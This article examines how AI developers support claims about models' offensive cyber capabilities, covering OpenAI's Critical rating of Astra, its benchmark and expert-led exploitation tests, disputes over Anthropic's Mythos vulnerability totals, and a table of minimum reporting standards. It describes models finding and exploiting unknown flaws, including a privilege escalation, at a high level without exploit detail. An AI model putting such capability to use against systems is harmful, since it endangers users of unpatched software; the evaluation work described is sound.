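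On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at Critical. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a group of testers.

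OpenAI based the decision on benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thought the model's training data might have included information about the benchmark's older flaws. It built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra scored 39.0%. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, while Sol broke into one.

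The expert-led tests bear most directly on the threshold. The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and could intervene only for safety and to check results. Besides breaking into the browser, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain higher privileges, all within 12 hours. It had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself at once, so these results came from a large search.

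Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results don't contradict each other, because Irregular used different targets and settings from OpenAI's and ran its tests without public internet access. But OpenAI describes only two complete successes of this kind and doesn't state how many targets its experts tried, so "many" is the least well-supported word in the claim that Astra meets the threshold.

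The decision is easier to defend as a precaution. A developer can reasonably act on evidence too weak for a rate claim, because wrongly clearing a model could lead to serious attacks, while wrongly calling it Critical delays a product. OpenAI published no total of the flaws Astra had found, and a total would have added little. A low total wouldn't have justified a release, since it might only have reflected a short search.

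### Totals that outsiders cannot inspect

In June, Schneier objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's totals on trust. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the unpublished data. The reader had a point, since the missing data could support either conclusion.

Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would endanger them. Because the details stay secret during the disclosure period, the company calls disclosed flaws a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do. It has promised much more detail once the patches are in wide use.

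The danger to users is a good reason to keep the technical details of an unpatched flaw secret, but not to withhold the figures on effort and failed searches needed to support a claim about rate.

Because publication lags behind discovery, the published list will fall short of what the model has found. But this supports less than it may seem to, since the unpublished findings could be easier or less serious on average. Outsiders also can't measure the lag properly. In September, VulnCheck found that Anthropic had updated its public ledger only twice, in bulk, and that the ledger's "public reveal" dates did not match the days when findings appeared.

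ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports a partial remedy from May. Letting partners share flaws gives readers more cases to examine, but the partners choose which ones to publish.

Outside security firms confirmed that most of the findings they reviewed are real, but they did not measure how much effort the search took or test whether another model would have found the same flaws. Their reviews therefore can't settle the disagreement between Schneier and the people who consider Mythos Preview the best at finding flaws.

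An outside evaluator could check more of developers' capability claims without endangering anyone. Irregular saw the flaws that Astra exploited and kept their details secret, but published the number of challenges the model attempted and failed. Anthropic could give an evaluator access to Mythos Preview and an older model, and let it publish both models' results on the same code. Readers would then not have to rely on the developer's word alone, though they would have to trust the evaluator, which may depend on AI developers for access and business.

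### What a report should state

Any report should specify whether it is about finding flaws, exploiting them or completing an intrusion. Beyond that, the minimum depends on the claim.

| Claim | Example | Minimum a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can find a serious flaw in a hardened browser | The exact version of the software and which protections were on; who confirmed the flaw and checked that it was new; what people contributed; when the details will become public |
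| Rate or cost | The model finds a confirmed flaw for every $500 spent | Every target searched, including those with no findings; the number of runs and the rule for stopping; the full cost, including failed runs and staff time; the number of distinct findings, who confirmed them and what share of candidates they checked |
| Comparison | The model finds more flaws than its predecessor, or than human experts | The exact version of each model; results on the same code with equal budgets and reviewers who didn't know the source of each report; the harness used; the spread over repeated runs; refusals, listed separately; for people, their experience, tools and hours |
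| Pace | The ability to find flaws doubles every six months | Results for several models released over time, on the same tasks and with the same limits; how the trend changes if one model is left out; whether the newest models are close to the maximum score |
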